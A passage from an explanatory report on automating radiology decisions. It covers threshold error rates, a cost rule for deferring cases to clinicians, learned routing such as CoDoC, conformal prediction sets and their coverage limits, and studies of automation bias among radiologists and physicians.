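|---|---|---|
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were right | 95.1% | 62.4% |
| Share of all automated answers that were wrong | about 5% | about 37% |

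The system left more cases to radiologists, but not nearly enough. Automating fewer cases should reduce errors if the curve relating errors to the automation rate stays fixed, so the curve must have become much worse. With a stricter set of thresholds, the system sent 83.7% of the new images to radiologists, but 22 of the 94 biopsy recommendations were still wrong.

Part of the decline came from the mix of patients. About 71% of the nodules in the first collection were cancerous, compared with 38% in the second, and a positive answer is less often right when fewer patients have the disease. If nothing else had changed, about 83% of the biopsy recommendations would have been right. The further fall to 62.4% shows that the system also worked less well on the new images. A hospital should therefore draw the curve from its own cases before it automates any decisions.

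### Errors per 1,000 orders

A threshold curve covers only the automated cases, but patients can also get the wrong scan after a clinician chooses from a list, so the total number of wrong scans also depends on how clinicians use those lists. At the rates in Kalra and colleagues' simulation, the system would assign protocols by itself for 690 of 1,000 orders, and 5% of these, or 34.5, would differ from the recorded protocol. It would suggest three protocols for each of the other 310 orders. The recorded protocol would be missing from 8% of these lists, or 24.8, and present in the other 285.2.

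| What clinicians do with the 310 lists | Errors in automation mode | Errors with a list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose correctly every time, even when the protocol is not listed | 34.5 | 0 | 34.5 |
| Always pick from the list, and choose correctly if they can | 34.5 | 24.8 | 59.3 |
| Always pick from the list, and choose wrongly on 5% of good lists | 34.5 | 39.1 | 73.6 |

The 5% in the last row is an assumption. More generally, if clinicians correct a share f of the bad lists and choose wrongly on a share w of the good ones:

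total errors = 34.5 + 24.8 × (1 − f) + 285.2 × w

The total number of errors more than doubles across the three rows, even though the model and its threshold stay the same. A low rate of wrong choices on good lists matters because there are so many good lists. If clinicians chose wrongly on 9% of them, those errors would outnumber the errors from all the bad lists together. These totals count any mismatch with the recorded protocol as an error.

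Kalra and colleagues' 92% applies only to the orders left over after automation. These are harder than average, because the system has already taken the ones the model found easy. On the automated orders, the correct protocol was in the top three at least 95% of the time, since it was in first place that often. Top-3 accuracy on all orders must therefore have been between 94.1% and 97.5%:

0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.92 = 0.941

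0.69 × 1.00 + 0.31 × 0.92 = 0.975

In daily use, radiologists would find the right protocol missing from one list in 12, but a department might expect one in 40 if the developer advertised the higher figure. The difference is smaller when the system automates fewer orders. In Nencka and colleagues' data, about 73% of orders would still have got a list, and those lists were almost as accurate as those for the full set. A buyer should ask for top-k accuracy on the deferred cases at the threshold the department plans to use.

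### A cost rule for automation

Whether the system should automate a case depends on what the clinician would do with it. Let p be the chance that the model's top answer is wrong, r the chance that a clinician with the list would choose wrongly, c the cost of the review, and C the cost of an error. The expected costs are:

automation: p × C

review: c + r × C

Automation is cheaper when p × C < c + r × C. Dividing both sides by C gives the rule:

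automate when p < r + c/C

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, calculate total loss in the same way. For an automated case, they count the loss from any AI error, and for a deferred case, they count the loss from any error in the final decision plus a penalty for asking a person.

For protocols, Nencka and colleagues assume one minute of a radiologist's time at $206 an hour, which gives c = $3.43. The table shows the highest risk of error at which automation is still worthwhile, assuming radiologists choose wrongly from the list 2% of the time. The last column applies when an automated error costs twice as much on average as a clinician's error.

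| Cost of a clinician's error (C) | Same cost for an automated error | Twice the cost for an automated error |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| $500 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| $5,000 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| $50,000 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

When errors do little harm, saving a minute can justify a fairly high risk. As the harm grows, the time saved matters less and the limit approaches r, which is above zero because the clinician makes mistakes too.

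The last column matters when an automated error is harder to catch. Suppose a second reader catches half of the cancers that the first radiologist misses, but nobody looks at a mammogram that the software has reported as normal. A missed cancer is then twice as likely to stay undetected after automation. If an automated error costs m times as much on average, the rule becomes:

automate when p < (r + c/C) / m

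With m = 2 and very costly errors, the model has to be wrong less than half as often as the clinician.

The rule assumes that p is a calibrated probability rather than a raw score. It also assumes that c includes the interruption as well as the minute, and that automating easy cases does not change how carefully clinicians handle the others.

Another assumption is that r is the clinician's error rate on cases like the one in question. Kalra and colleagues' lists were for harder orders than the automated group's, so automation isn't necessarily safer just because its error rate was 5% while 8% of the lists lacked the right protocol. On the 690 easier orders, radiologists with a list might well have been wrong only 2% of the time, making about 14 errors instead of automation's 34.5. Automation would then have saved about $2,370 of radiologist time and caused nearly 21 extra errors, or about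 $114 saved per extra error. A repeated MRI probably costs more than that, so the threshold would be too low. Raising it would remove the riskiest orders from automation first, if the score ranks them well.

### Learned routing

The cost rule uses a single error rate for the clinician, but clinicians also find some cases harder than others. A department can use past cases to estimate whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right on each new case.

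#### Thresholds chosen for the team

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, kept fixed thresholds but chose them based on how well the model and a radiologist performed together. Their data were nearly 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. If the model's score was below a lower threshold, the system classed the mammogram as normal. If it was above an upper threshold, a "safety net" classed it as suspicious. The radiologist's original decision stood for scores in between.

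The table gives results for 82,851 examinations from two sites that supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared. Each pair of settings gives the sensitivity used to set the lower threshold and the specificity used to set the upper one.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations triaged as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
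| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, settings 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, settings 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, settings 99% and 97% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The model was worse than the radiologist overall, but the middle combination did better than either on both measures. This was possible because the system used the model's answers only for mammograms with very high or very low scores, where the model did better than radiologists. The other combinations show that a screening programme can detect more cancers if it accepts a smaller reduction in work.

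The study included only cancers that routine double reading had found, so the results don't cover any that both readers missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer. Vara, which sells this kind of software, funded the work.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes routine use of a system whose "normal" tags were not final. In the group read with AI support, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, but 8,032 of these still went to a consensus meeting, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. If the tags had been final, about 1,885 women would have avoided an unnecessary recall, and 20 would have had a cancer go undetected.

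#### CoDoC

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a system called CoDoC, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC is a small program that sits on top of an existing diagnostic model and needs only its score. It works as follows:

- It collects past cases with the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true answer from a biopsy or laboratory test.
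- For each score, it estimates how often the model and the clinician are right, separately for patients with and without the disease.
- It combines these estimates into one measure of who has the advantage, using the weight the hospital gives to missed disease and to false alarms.
- For a new case, it uses the model's answer if the model has the advantage at that score, and otherwise defers to the clinician.

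A simple search for the best thresholds can find many that work equally well on a small set of past cases, with no way to tell which will work on new ones. CoDoC smooths its estimates by combining data from cases with similar scores. The two methods gave nearly identical results with a large set of past cases, but CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened in England, where two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this full process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity. False alarms fell by about a fifth, although the figure in the abstract is a quarter. Human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

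In one American test, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. The test included only about 30 cancers, so one missed case would have changed the sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

Routing cases to a clinician can't help if the clinician's judgment doesn't improve on the model's. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested five commercial products that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using records from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three products but not for the two most accurate ones. To see whether a better method could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test cases and defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with these advantages, it barely improved on using those two products without routing. A hospital could run the same check on its own records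 before paying for a routing system.

CoDoC also needs local cases. When the researchers moved the British mammography model to an American screening centre, its accuracy fell. They retrained only the routing, using cases from the new centre. The combined system then outperformed both the model alone and the local radiologists, with about half as many human readings.

Other researchers have used more than the diagnostic score. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) gave a deferral system information about its own uncertainty. When detecting fluid around the lungs, the system deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% without that information, at the same F1 score. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, radiologists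 were better at recognising severe scarring and the model was better at the early stages. Routing cases between them cut the number of radiologist assessments by 74% to 92%.

#### Three options instead of two

All these systems choose between the model and a person. Gao and colleagues add a third option, in which the radiologist reads the image with the AI's answer, which may change the decision. Their data came from 159 radiologists who had assessed 324 chest X-rays under different conditions. They used 259 of the images to train a program that predicts the result of each option from the image, the AI's probability and the finding in question, and kept the other 65 for testing.

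The score for each case is 1 − |ρ − y|, where ρ is the reported probability of the finding and y is 1 if the finding is present and 0 otherwise. A radiologist who gives an 80% probability to a finding that is present scores 0.80. Gao and colleagues then subtract a penalty whenever a radiologist takes part. The table compares their routing with the best single option, which they chose using the training images and applied to every test case.

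| Cost of a radiologist | Finding | Cases with a radiologist | Routing, after cost | Best single option, after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Airspace opacity | 93.8% | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| 0 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 78.5% | 0.768 | 0.743 |
| 0.02 | Airspace opacity | 53.8% | 0.763 | 0.751 |
| 0.02 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 1.5% | 0.767 | 0.723 |
| 0.05 | Airspace opacity | 7.7% | 0.716 | 0.697 |
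| 0.05 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 0% | 0.768 | 0.768 |

An airspace opacity is a pale area where the lung should contain air, and a cardiomediastinal abnormality affects the heart or the centre of the chest. When the cost assigned to a human reading was 0.10 or more, the program used AI alone for every case. The program needs no retraining when this cost changes, so a hospital could ask for fewer human readings on a busy night and more on a quiet one.

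How much radiologists improved the score depended on the finding. For cardiomediastinal abnormalities, the score was 0.768 both without radiologists and when they took part in 78.5% of cases. For opacities, involving radiologists in nearly every case raised the score from 0.697 to 0.795.

Much of the benefit therefore came from treating the two findings differently, which does not require a learned program. A fixed rule could use AI alone for cardiomediastinal abnormalities and a radiologist with AI for opacities. At a cost of 0.02, this rule would have averaged 0.760 on the test images, compared with 0.765 for learned routing and 0.737 for the best single option. The rule was chosen with hindsight, and 65 images are too few to tell whether the 0.005 difference is real. But a department with few past cases could reasonably start with one rule per finding.

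## How long the list should be

Kalra and colleagues' simulation listed three protocols for every deferred order, and Nencka and colleagues measured lists of five and ten. The length of these lists doesn't depend on how clear the order is. A prediction set is a list of candidates whose length varies with the model's uncertainty about the case, so hard orders can get longer lists than easy ones.

The table shows an invented model's probabilities for two head MRI orders, in a department with only five head protocols.

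| Rank | Order A: "memory loss" | Order B: "headache and double vision" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine brain, 91% | Brain with contrast, 34% |
| 2 | Brain with contrast, 4% | Eye sockets, 27% |
| 3 | Blood vessels, 3% | Blood vessels, 19% |
| 4 | Eye sockets, 1% | Routine brain, 13% |
| 5 | Pituitary gland, 1% | Pituitary gland, 7% |

A fixed list of three shows the first three rows for both orders. A prediction set containing every protocol with a probability of at least 12% shows one protocol for order A and four for order B.

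If the probabilities are calibrated, the fixed list contains the right protocol 98% of the time for orders like A and 80% of the time for orders like B. The prediction set contains it 91% of the time for A and 93% for B. With equal numbers of both orders, the prediction set contains the right protocol more often (92% against 89%) and is shorter on average (2.5 protocols against 3). However, it misses the right protocol more often on the easy orders, for which the fixed list is longer than necessary.

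### Setting the cut-off

A department could choose the 12% by eye, but then it would not know how often the right protocol would be missing. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005, derives the cut-off from past cases and works even when the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction:

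- The department sets aside n past cases that the model did not train on, each with its correct answer. These are the calibration cases.
- Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gave the right protocol 70%, the score is 0.30.
- The department chooses the error rate α that it will tolerate, such as 10%, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
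- The cut-off q is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
- For a new case, the set contains every answer for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than q.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the position is 100 × 0.90 = 90. If the 90th score is 0.88, the set contains every protocol with a probability of at least 0.12, as in the table.

A set covers a case if it contains the correct answer, and coverage here means the share of cases that the sets cover. (Rabanser and Papernot use the same word for the automation rate.) Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, give the guarantee with both its limits:

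1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

For 99 calibration cases, this is between 90% and 91%. The upper limit assumes that no two scores are the same.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. The new order's correct protocol also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new order is like the old ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. The set misses the correct protocol only if its score is among the ten highest, which has a 10% chance. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its sets have to be longer.

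With a fixed list, the department chooses the length first and then measures the coverage, which is the list's top-k accuracy.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a department might have drawn, but a department draws only one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may rely on too few cases because the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. With nine cases and a 90% target, the cut-off is the highest of the nine scores. If all nine cases are fairly easy, the cut-off is too low for the orders that follow. Long-run coverage has a 0.8⁹, or about 13%, chance of being below 80%. With 99 cases, it would usually be between about 83% and 95%, and with 999, between 88% and 92%. A department should probably aim for 999 cases.

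### When average coverage misleads

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that the new case could equally well have appeared at any point among the old ones. A new scanner, a redesigned order form or a change in the hospital's patient mix can break this condition.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested conformal prediction on microscope images of tissue from five clinics. Coverage met the target on new images from the three clinics that had supplied the training data, but not on images from the other two. It also missed the target when the clinics stayed the same and only the share of images showing a tumour changed. Recalculating the cut-off with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage.

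Even when the condition holds, coverage can be high overall but low for some patients. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If coverage is 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients, the average is still just over 90%. In their own test on seven skin conditions, coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common class, and below it for all the others, including melanoma.

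Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, work out how far coverage can fall for patients with a condition. If π is the share of patients who have it:

coverage among patients with the condition ≥ 1 − α/π

Lists that include the correct diagnosis for 90% of all patients can include it for as few as 56% of those with a condition that affects 23% of patients. When the condition is rarer than the error rate α, as cancer is in breast screening, the lists can meet the overall target and still miss every case.

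Li and colleagues then showed a failure of this kind on real records. Their model predicted whether people with lung cancer would die within two years, using 123 patients of whom 28 did. The system released a patient without human review if the set contained only "survives". At first it sent everyone to review. The researchers then made a common correction to the scores, because deaths were rarer in this group than in the group that had supplied the training data. Averaged over 200 random splits of the patients, the results were:

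| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent to human review | 100% | 42.5% |
| Coverage of all patients | 91.7% | 91.0% |
| Coverage of patients who died | 100% | 61.0% |
| Patients who died, released without review | 0% | 39.0% |

A manager who saw only the first two rows would have thought the correction a success.

One remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each answer, using only the calibration cases with that answer. The guarantee then applies to each answer separately, but rare answers rarely have enough cases. With a 90% target, each cut-off needs at least nine. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the sorted scores, so the method has to include that answer in every set. In the lung cancer data, separate cut-offs reduced the share of deaths released without review from 39% to 1.7%, but mainly by sending 95.6% of patients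 to review.

If jaw scans were as rare as in Chillakuru and colleagues' data, a department would need about 3,800 head MRI orders to collect nine jaw scans, and until then the jaw protocol would appear on every list. If the department had 30 protocols this rare, every list would have at least 30 entries. A single cut-off for the common protocols, with written rules to catch the rare ones, would be more practical.

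### Acting alone when the set has one member

Prediction sets seem to offer an easy way to divide cases between the two modes. If the set has one member, the system acts on it, and if it has more, a clinician chooses. With 90% coverage, a department might expect no more than 10% of the automatic answers to be wrong, but the guarantee does not say that. Suppose the sets for 1,000 orders turn out like this:

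| Type of set | Orders | Correct protocol in the set | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 600 | 85% | 90 |
| Two or more members | 400 | 97.5% | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |

The sets include the correct protocol exactly 90% of the time, which meets the target, yet 15% of the automatic protocols are wrong. The overall rate still reaches 90% because the long sets, which a clinician reviews anyway, include the correct protocol more often.

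If a share u of the sets have one member, up to α/u of those sets can be wrong without pushing coverage below the target. For α = 10% and u = 60%, that is 16.7%. In the most extreme example from Mehrtens and colleagues, a model choosing between two answers returns both for 90% of cases and only the wrong one for the other 10%. Coverage is then 90% even though every automatic answer is wrong.

Real models do better than this because their one-member sets tend to be the easier cases. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that this advantage comes from the model's own scores, and that a department could get the same benefit by automating the model's most confident answers. With the scores used above, a set has one member when the top probability is at least 0.12 and the second is below that. In a department with 200 protocols, the top one could have a probability of 0.15, with the remaining 0.85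 spread thinly over the others. The set would have one member, and the system would act on an answer that was probably wrong. Some versions of conformal prediction avoid this by adding up the probabilities from the top of the ranking, which usually gives a long set for such an order.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) reports good results from the one-member rule on prostate biopsies, with coverage set at 99.9%. Of 794 biopsies, 619 had a one-member set, and only one of those was wrong. The other 175 went to a pathologist. Without the sets, the model made 14 errors on the same 794 biopsies.

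The strict target explains much of this. With α = 0.1% and 78% of sets having one member, the expected error rate among those sets could not exceed about 0.13%. With a 90% coverage target, the limit would have been almost 13%. The comparison with 14 errors also overstates the benefit of the sets, since a plain confidence threshold that deferred 22% of biopsies would have removed many of those errors. When Olsson and colleagues moved the model to a different scanner, the sets missed the right answer more often than the target allowed.

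### Controlling the errors in automation mode

A department that wants at most 5% of its automatic answers to be wrong should set a limit on that figure itself. Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, do this for head CT. Their model gives each scan a probability of a major abnormality, such as bleeding or a tumour. Despite its name, conformal triage never builds a prediction set. It sorts scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups as follows:

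- The hospital collects recent scans of its own and records which ones are abnormal.
- Starting with the strictest threshold for "high risk", the software counts the errors among the scans above it. It then calculates an upper confidence limit for the error rate, which is higher than the observed rate to allow for chance.
- It lowers the threshold step by step for as long as this limit stays within the hospital's target.
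- It sets the threshold for "low risk" in the same way from the other end of the scale.
- Scans between the two thresholds are uncertain, and the software makes no prediction for them.

The targets apply to the positive predictive value (the share of "high-risk" scans that are abnormal) and the negative predictive value (the share of "low-risk" scans that are normal). Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the method reduced false positives from 233 to 8 and left 14% of scans uncertain. In their text, they give the 14% figure for a 90% target for positive predictive value, but the closest match in their tables has a 95% target.

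The results were worse for the low-risk group. The researchers calibrated the thresholds on routine scans, with labels taken from the radiology reports, then tested them on 827 other scans that a senior neuroradiologist had labelled carefully. With a 95% target for both predictive values and one of their three ways of calculating the risk, the negative predictive value was 89.3%, so about one "low-risk" scan in nine was abnormal. Angelopoulos and colleagues blame the routine reports, which had probably missed some abnormalities. A statistical guarantee can't correct errors in the labels used for calibration.

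The upper confidence limit also shows how much evidence a department needs. If the model makes no errors on n automatic cases, the 95% upper limit for its error rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

It takes 59 cases without an error to support a limit of 5%, and 299 to support a limit of 1%.

#### Serious conditions

A low error rate among all automatic cases can still hide many errors in patients with a dangerous disease. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, therefore measure how often patients with a serious condition get a harmful action, such as no action on an abnormal chest X-ray. Their method builds prediction sets with an extra penalty for choices that lead to such an action. In a test on past chest X-rays, it reduced these errors from 4.68% to 0.54%. It did so by recommending more caution for everyone, and the average cost of its actions on the researchers' own scale rose from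 0.39 to 1.18. (Always taking the safest action would have cost 2.94.)

Li and Yu also make no claim when there are too few cases. Their system made no harmful errors on 42 patients with squamous-cell skin cancer, but by the formula above, the upper limit on the error rate is still 6.9%, or 21.6% after allowing for the many versions of the system they tested. They therefore could not certify an error rate below 5%.

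#### Lists for the deferred cases

A system with two modes also needs reliable lists for the cases it defers. These are harder than average, so a cut-off calculated from all cases may be too strict and leave out the right answer too often. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) describes StratCP, a method that first selects cases for automatic action while keeping the expected share of errors among them below a limit, such as 5%. It then applies the same selection to the calibration cases and calculates the cut-off for the lists from only those it would have deferred. Coverage of 95% then means that the lists include the right answer for 95% of deferred cases.

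The researchers tested StratCP on eye images and pathology slides. In the search for a particular mutation in brain tumours, where the error limit was 5%, 9.6% of the cases that ordinary conformal prediction selected were wrong, compared with 4.6% for StratCP. For a choice among 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, but StratCP selected about 119 patients for action and the ordinary method about 98. The same design would suit protocol assignment well, because a department could set the error rate for automatic protocols separately from the coverage of the lists.

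### Whether variable lists help people choose

A guarantee about what is on the list is useful only if people choose well from it. Cresswell and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 450 people recruited online. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or saying what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. One group had no help, one saw the model's top three answers, and one saw conformal sets. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list as closely as they could. The conformal sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 members, depending on the task.

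The table gives the effect on accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between people. A value of about 0.5 is a medium effect.

| Comparison | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three against no help | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conformal sets against no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal sets against top three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

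Conformal sets beat the fixed list in all three tasks. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. The advantage was greatest when the set had one member. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with a method that gave slightly longer sets (2.8 members instead of 2.5), accuracy fell to 56.9%.

The sets did not consistently save time. People were clearly faster with them only in the task with names, and in the emotion task the group with no help was the fastest on average. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading a list can cancel out the time it saves.

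Participants did not have to be clinicians and none of the tasks was clinical, so these effects may not carry over to radiologists. The fixed list was also weaker than those in most protocol systems because it did not show how the model ranked the three answers. Participants could identify the model's top answer when a conformal set had only one member, but not from the fixed list. A ranked list of three would always have shown the top answer and might have narrowed the gap.

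The model alone was more accurate than people using conformal sets in two of the three tasks. In the emotion task, its top answer was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more than people who had its help. If people often overrule correct answers, a better list is not enough to make decision support the better choice.

Hullman and colleagues make a more basic objection: the best way to use a prediction set is "underdefined". A set does not show how likely each member is. With a cut-off of 12%, a doctor looking at a photograph of a patient's skin would see the same set, psoriasis and melanoma, whether the chance of melanoma was 13% or 80%. A doctor who always guards against the worst possibility would refer the patient in both cases, but one who weighs the risk against the cost of a referral needs the probabilities. The cost rule for automation requires them too.

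The trial counted every mistake equally, so its results do not refute this objection. Hullman and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure of a decision when some errors do much more harm than others, as when a doctor sends a melanoma home. But the objection applies mainly to showing a set by itself. Software could use a conformal cut-off to set the list's length and still rank the protocols and show a calibrated probability beside each.

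Nobody appears to have published a study in which clinicians read cases with and without conformal sets. Radiology researchers have mostly tested the sets on stored images, as Gamble, Faghani and Erickson (2024) did with 491 head CT scans in *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning*. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) lists a trial with radiologists as future work. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* comes a little closer to practice by comparing the sets with labels that several experts gave the same images of cervical cells. Those sets reliably contained the right answer but often added unlikely ones, which a clinician would have to spend time dismissing.

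The closest evidence from radiologists is a randomised experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher with a list of five possible diagnoses from GPT-4 than with no help, and 5.0 points higher with a single diagnosis, but both differences could be due to chance. Every list had five entries, even when the diagnosis was obvious, so the experiment did not test whether a shorter list would have helped more on easy cases.

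## How clinicians respond to one answer, a list or no answer

A clinician who sees a model's suggestion can mistakenly reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Average accuracy can hide both errors. If a model's suggestions correct ten decisions and make eight others wrong, accuracy barely changes, although 18 patients got a different decision. The most useful experiments therefore separate the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong.

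### One answer

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly produced by an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

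| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The figures don't include readings made without a suggestion, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have done alone.

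AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. The readers seem to have taken an unmarked image as a suggestion that the breast was normal. Eye tracking showed that their gaze rested on these images slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. Both changes are small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so looking less is probably only part of the explanation.

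False marks did much less harm. On the 14 cases where the tool had raised a false alarm, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One normal mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had flagged something suspicious in it on their own, but only two did with the tool, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. The tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test, so the study shows the effect of a miss but doesn't indicate how often misses occur.

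#### Average effects on chest X-rays

Collab-CXR is a public dataset from an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays with and without a model's predictions. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for 227 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 findings. The radiologists had taken part in one of three designs:

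- 159 read some patients with AI and different patients without it. (Gao and colleagues appear to have used this group's readings to train their routing program.)
- 33 read the same patients both ways in separate sessions, with and without the clinical history.
- 35 read 50 patients alone and then read them again with AI, so their results combine the effect of AI with that of a second look.

Martin counted any probability above 50% as a "yes" and compared it with the average judgment of five experts. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. With 15 findings per patient, the difference is roughly one more correct answer for every 13 patients.

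The gain may have been so small partly because the radiologists used the predictions too little. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) report in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* that Agarwal and colleagues found "automation neglect", meaning that radiologists gave the model's predictions less weight than they deserved. This is the opposite of automation bias, but a radiologist can show both by ignoring good advice on one case and following bad advice on another.

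Martin also looked at which radiologists gained most. He measured each one's accuracy without AI and the gap between that accuracy and their average confidence. A radiologist who gives a 20% probability of a fracture has chosen "no fracture" with 80% confidence. If a radiologist's confidence averages 96% but 90% of their choices are correct, the gap is six percentage points.

Among radiologists with similar gaps, those with lower accuracy gained more from AI, by 0.69 percentage points per standard deviation of accuracy. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps gained more, by 0.49 percentage points per standard deviation of the gap. This makes sense because people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to take advice. However, the result is only an association, and it was not statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration.

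Commercial products may not improve accuracy. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues in Munich, in which five radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,200 patients alone and with each of four AI products. None of the products consistently improved accuracy. Some pairings of radiologist and product did worse on nodules and on fluid around the lungs, because the radiologist reported more findings that weren't there. Yet four of the five radiologists felt more confident with AI, and three read faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case. In the Nottingham study, by contrast, readers often dismissed false marks. A department can't assume that its radiologists will catch one type of error more easily than the other.

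#### Evidence beside the answer

Clinicians might judge an answer better if they could see the evidence for it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 written questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with their sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

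The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. The table shows how often they made the right choice when they and the model had disagreed.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong, physician right: physician held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

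Physicians accepted the model's answer more often when its sources seemed to support it, whether the answer was right or wrong. The sources may not have caused this, since a physician who already found the answer persuasive may have read them more generously. The figures for wrong answers also come from only 48 decisions. Still, a link to a guideline does not guarantee that a clinician will notice a mistake.

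### Reports that the model fills in

A prefilled report gives a single answer for every finding, and the radiologist changes whatever is wrong. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of reporting the same 35 bedside chest X-rays: free text, a template with drop-down menus, and the same template with the model's answers already filled in. The eight readers were four novices, including two medical students, and four residents with more training.

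The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the majority view of six experts. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | Readers | Free text | Template | Template filled in by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
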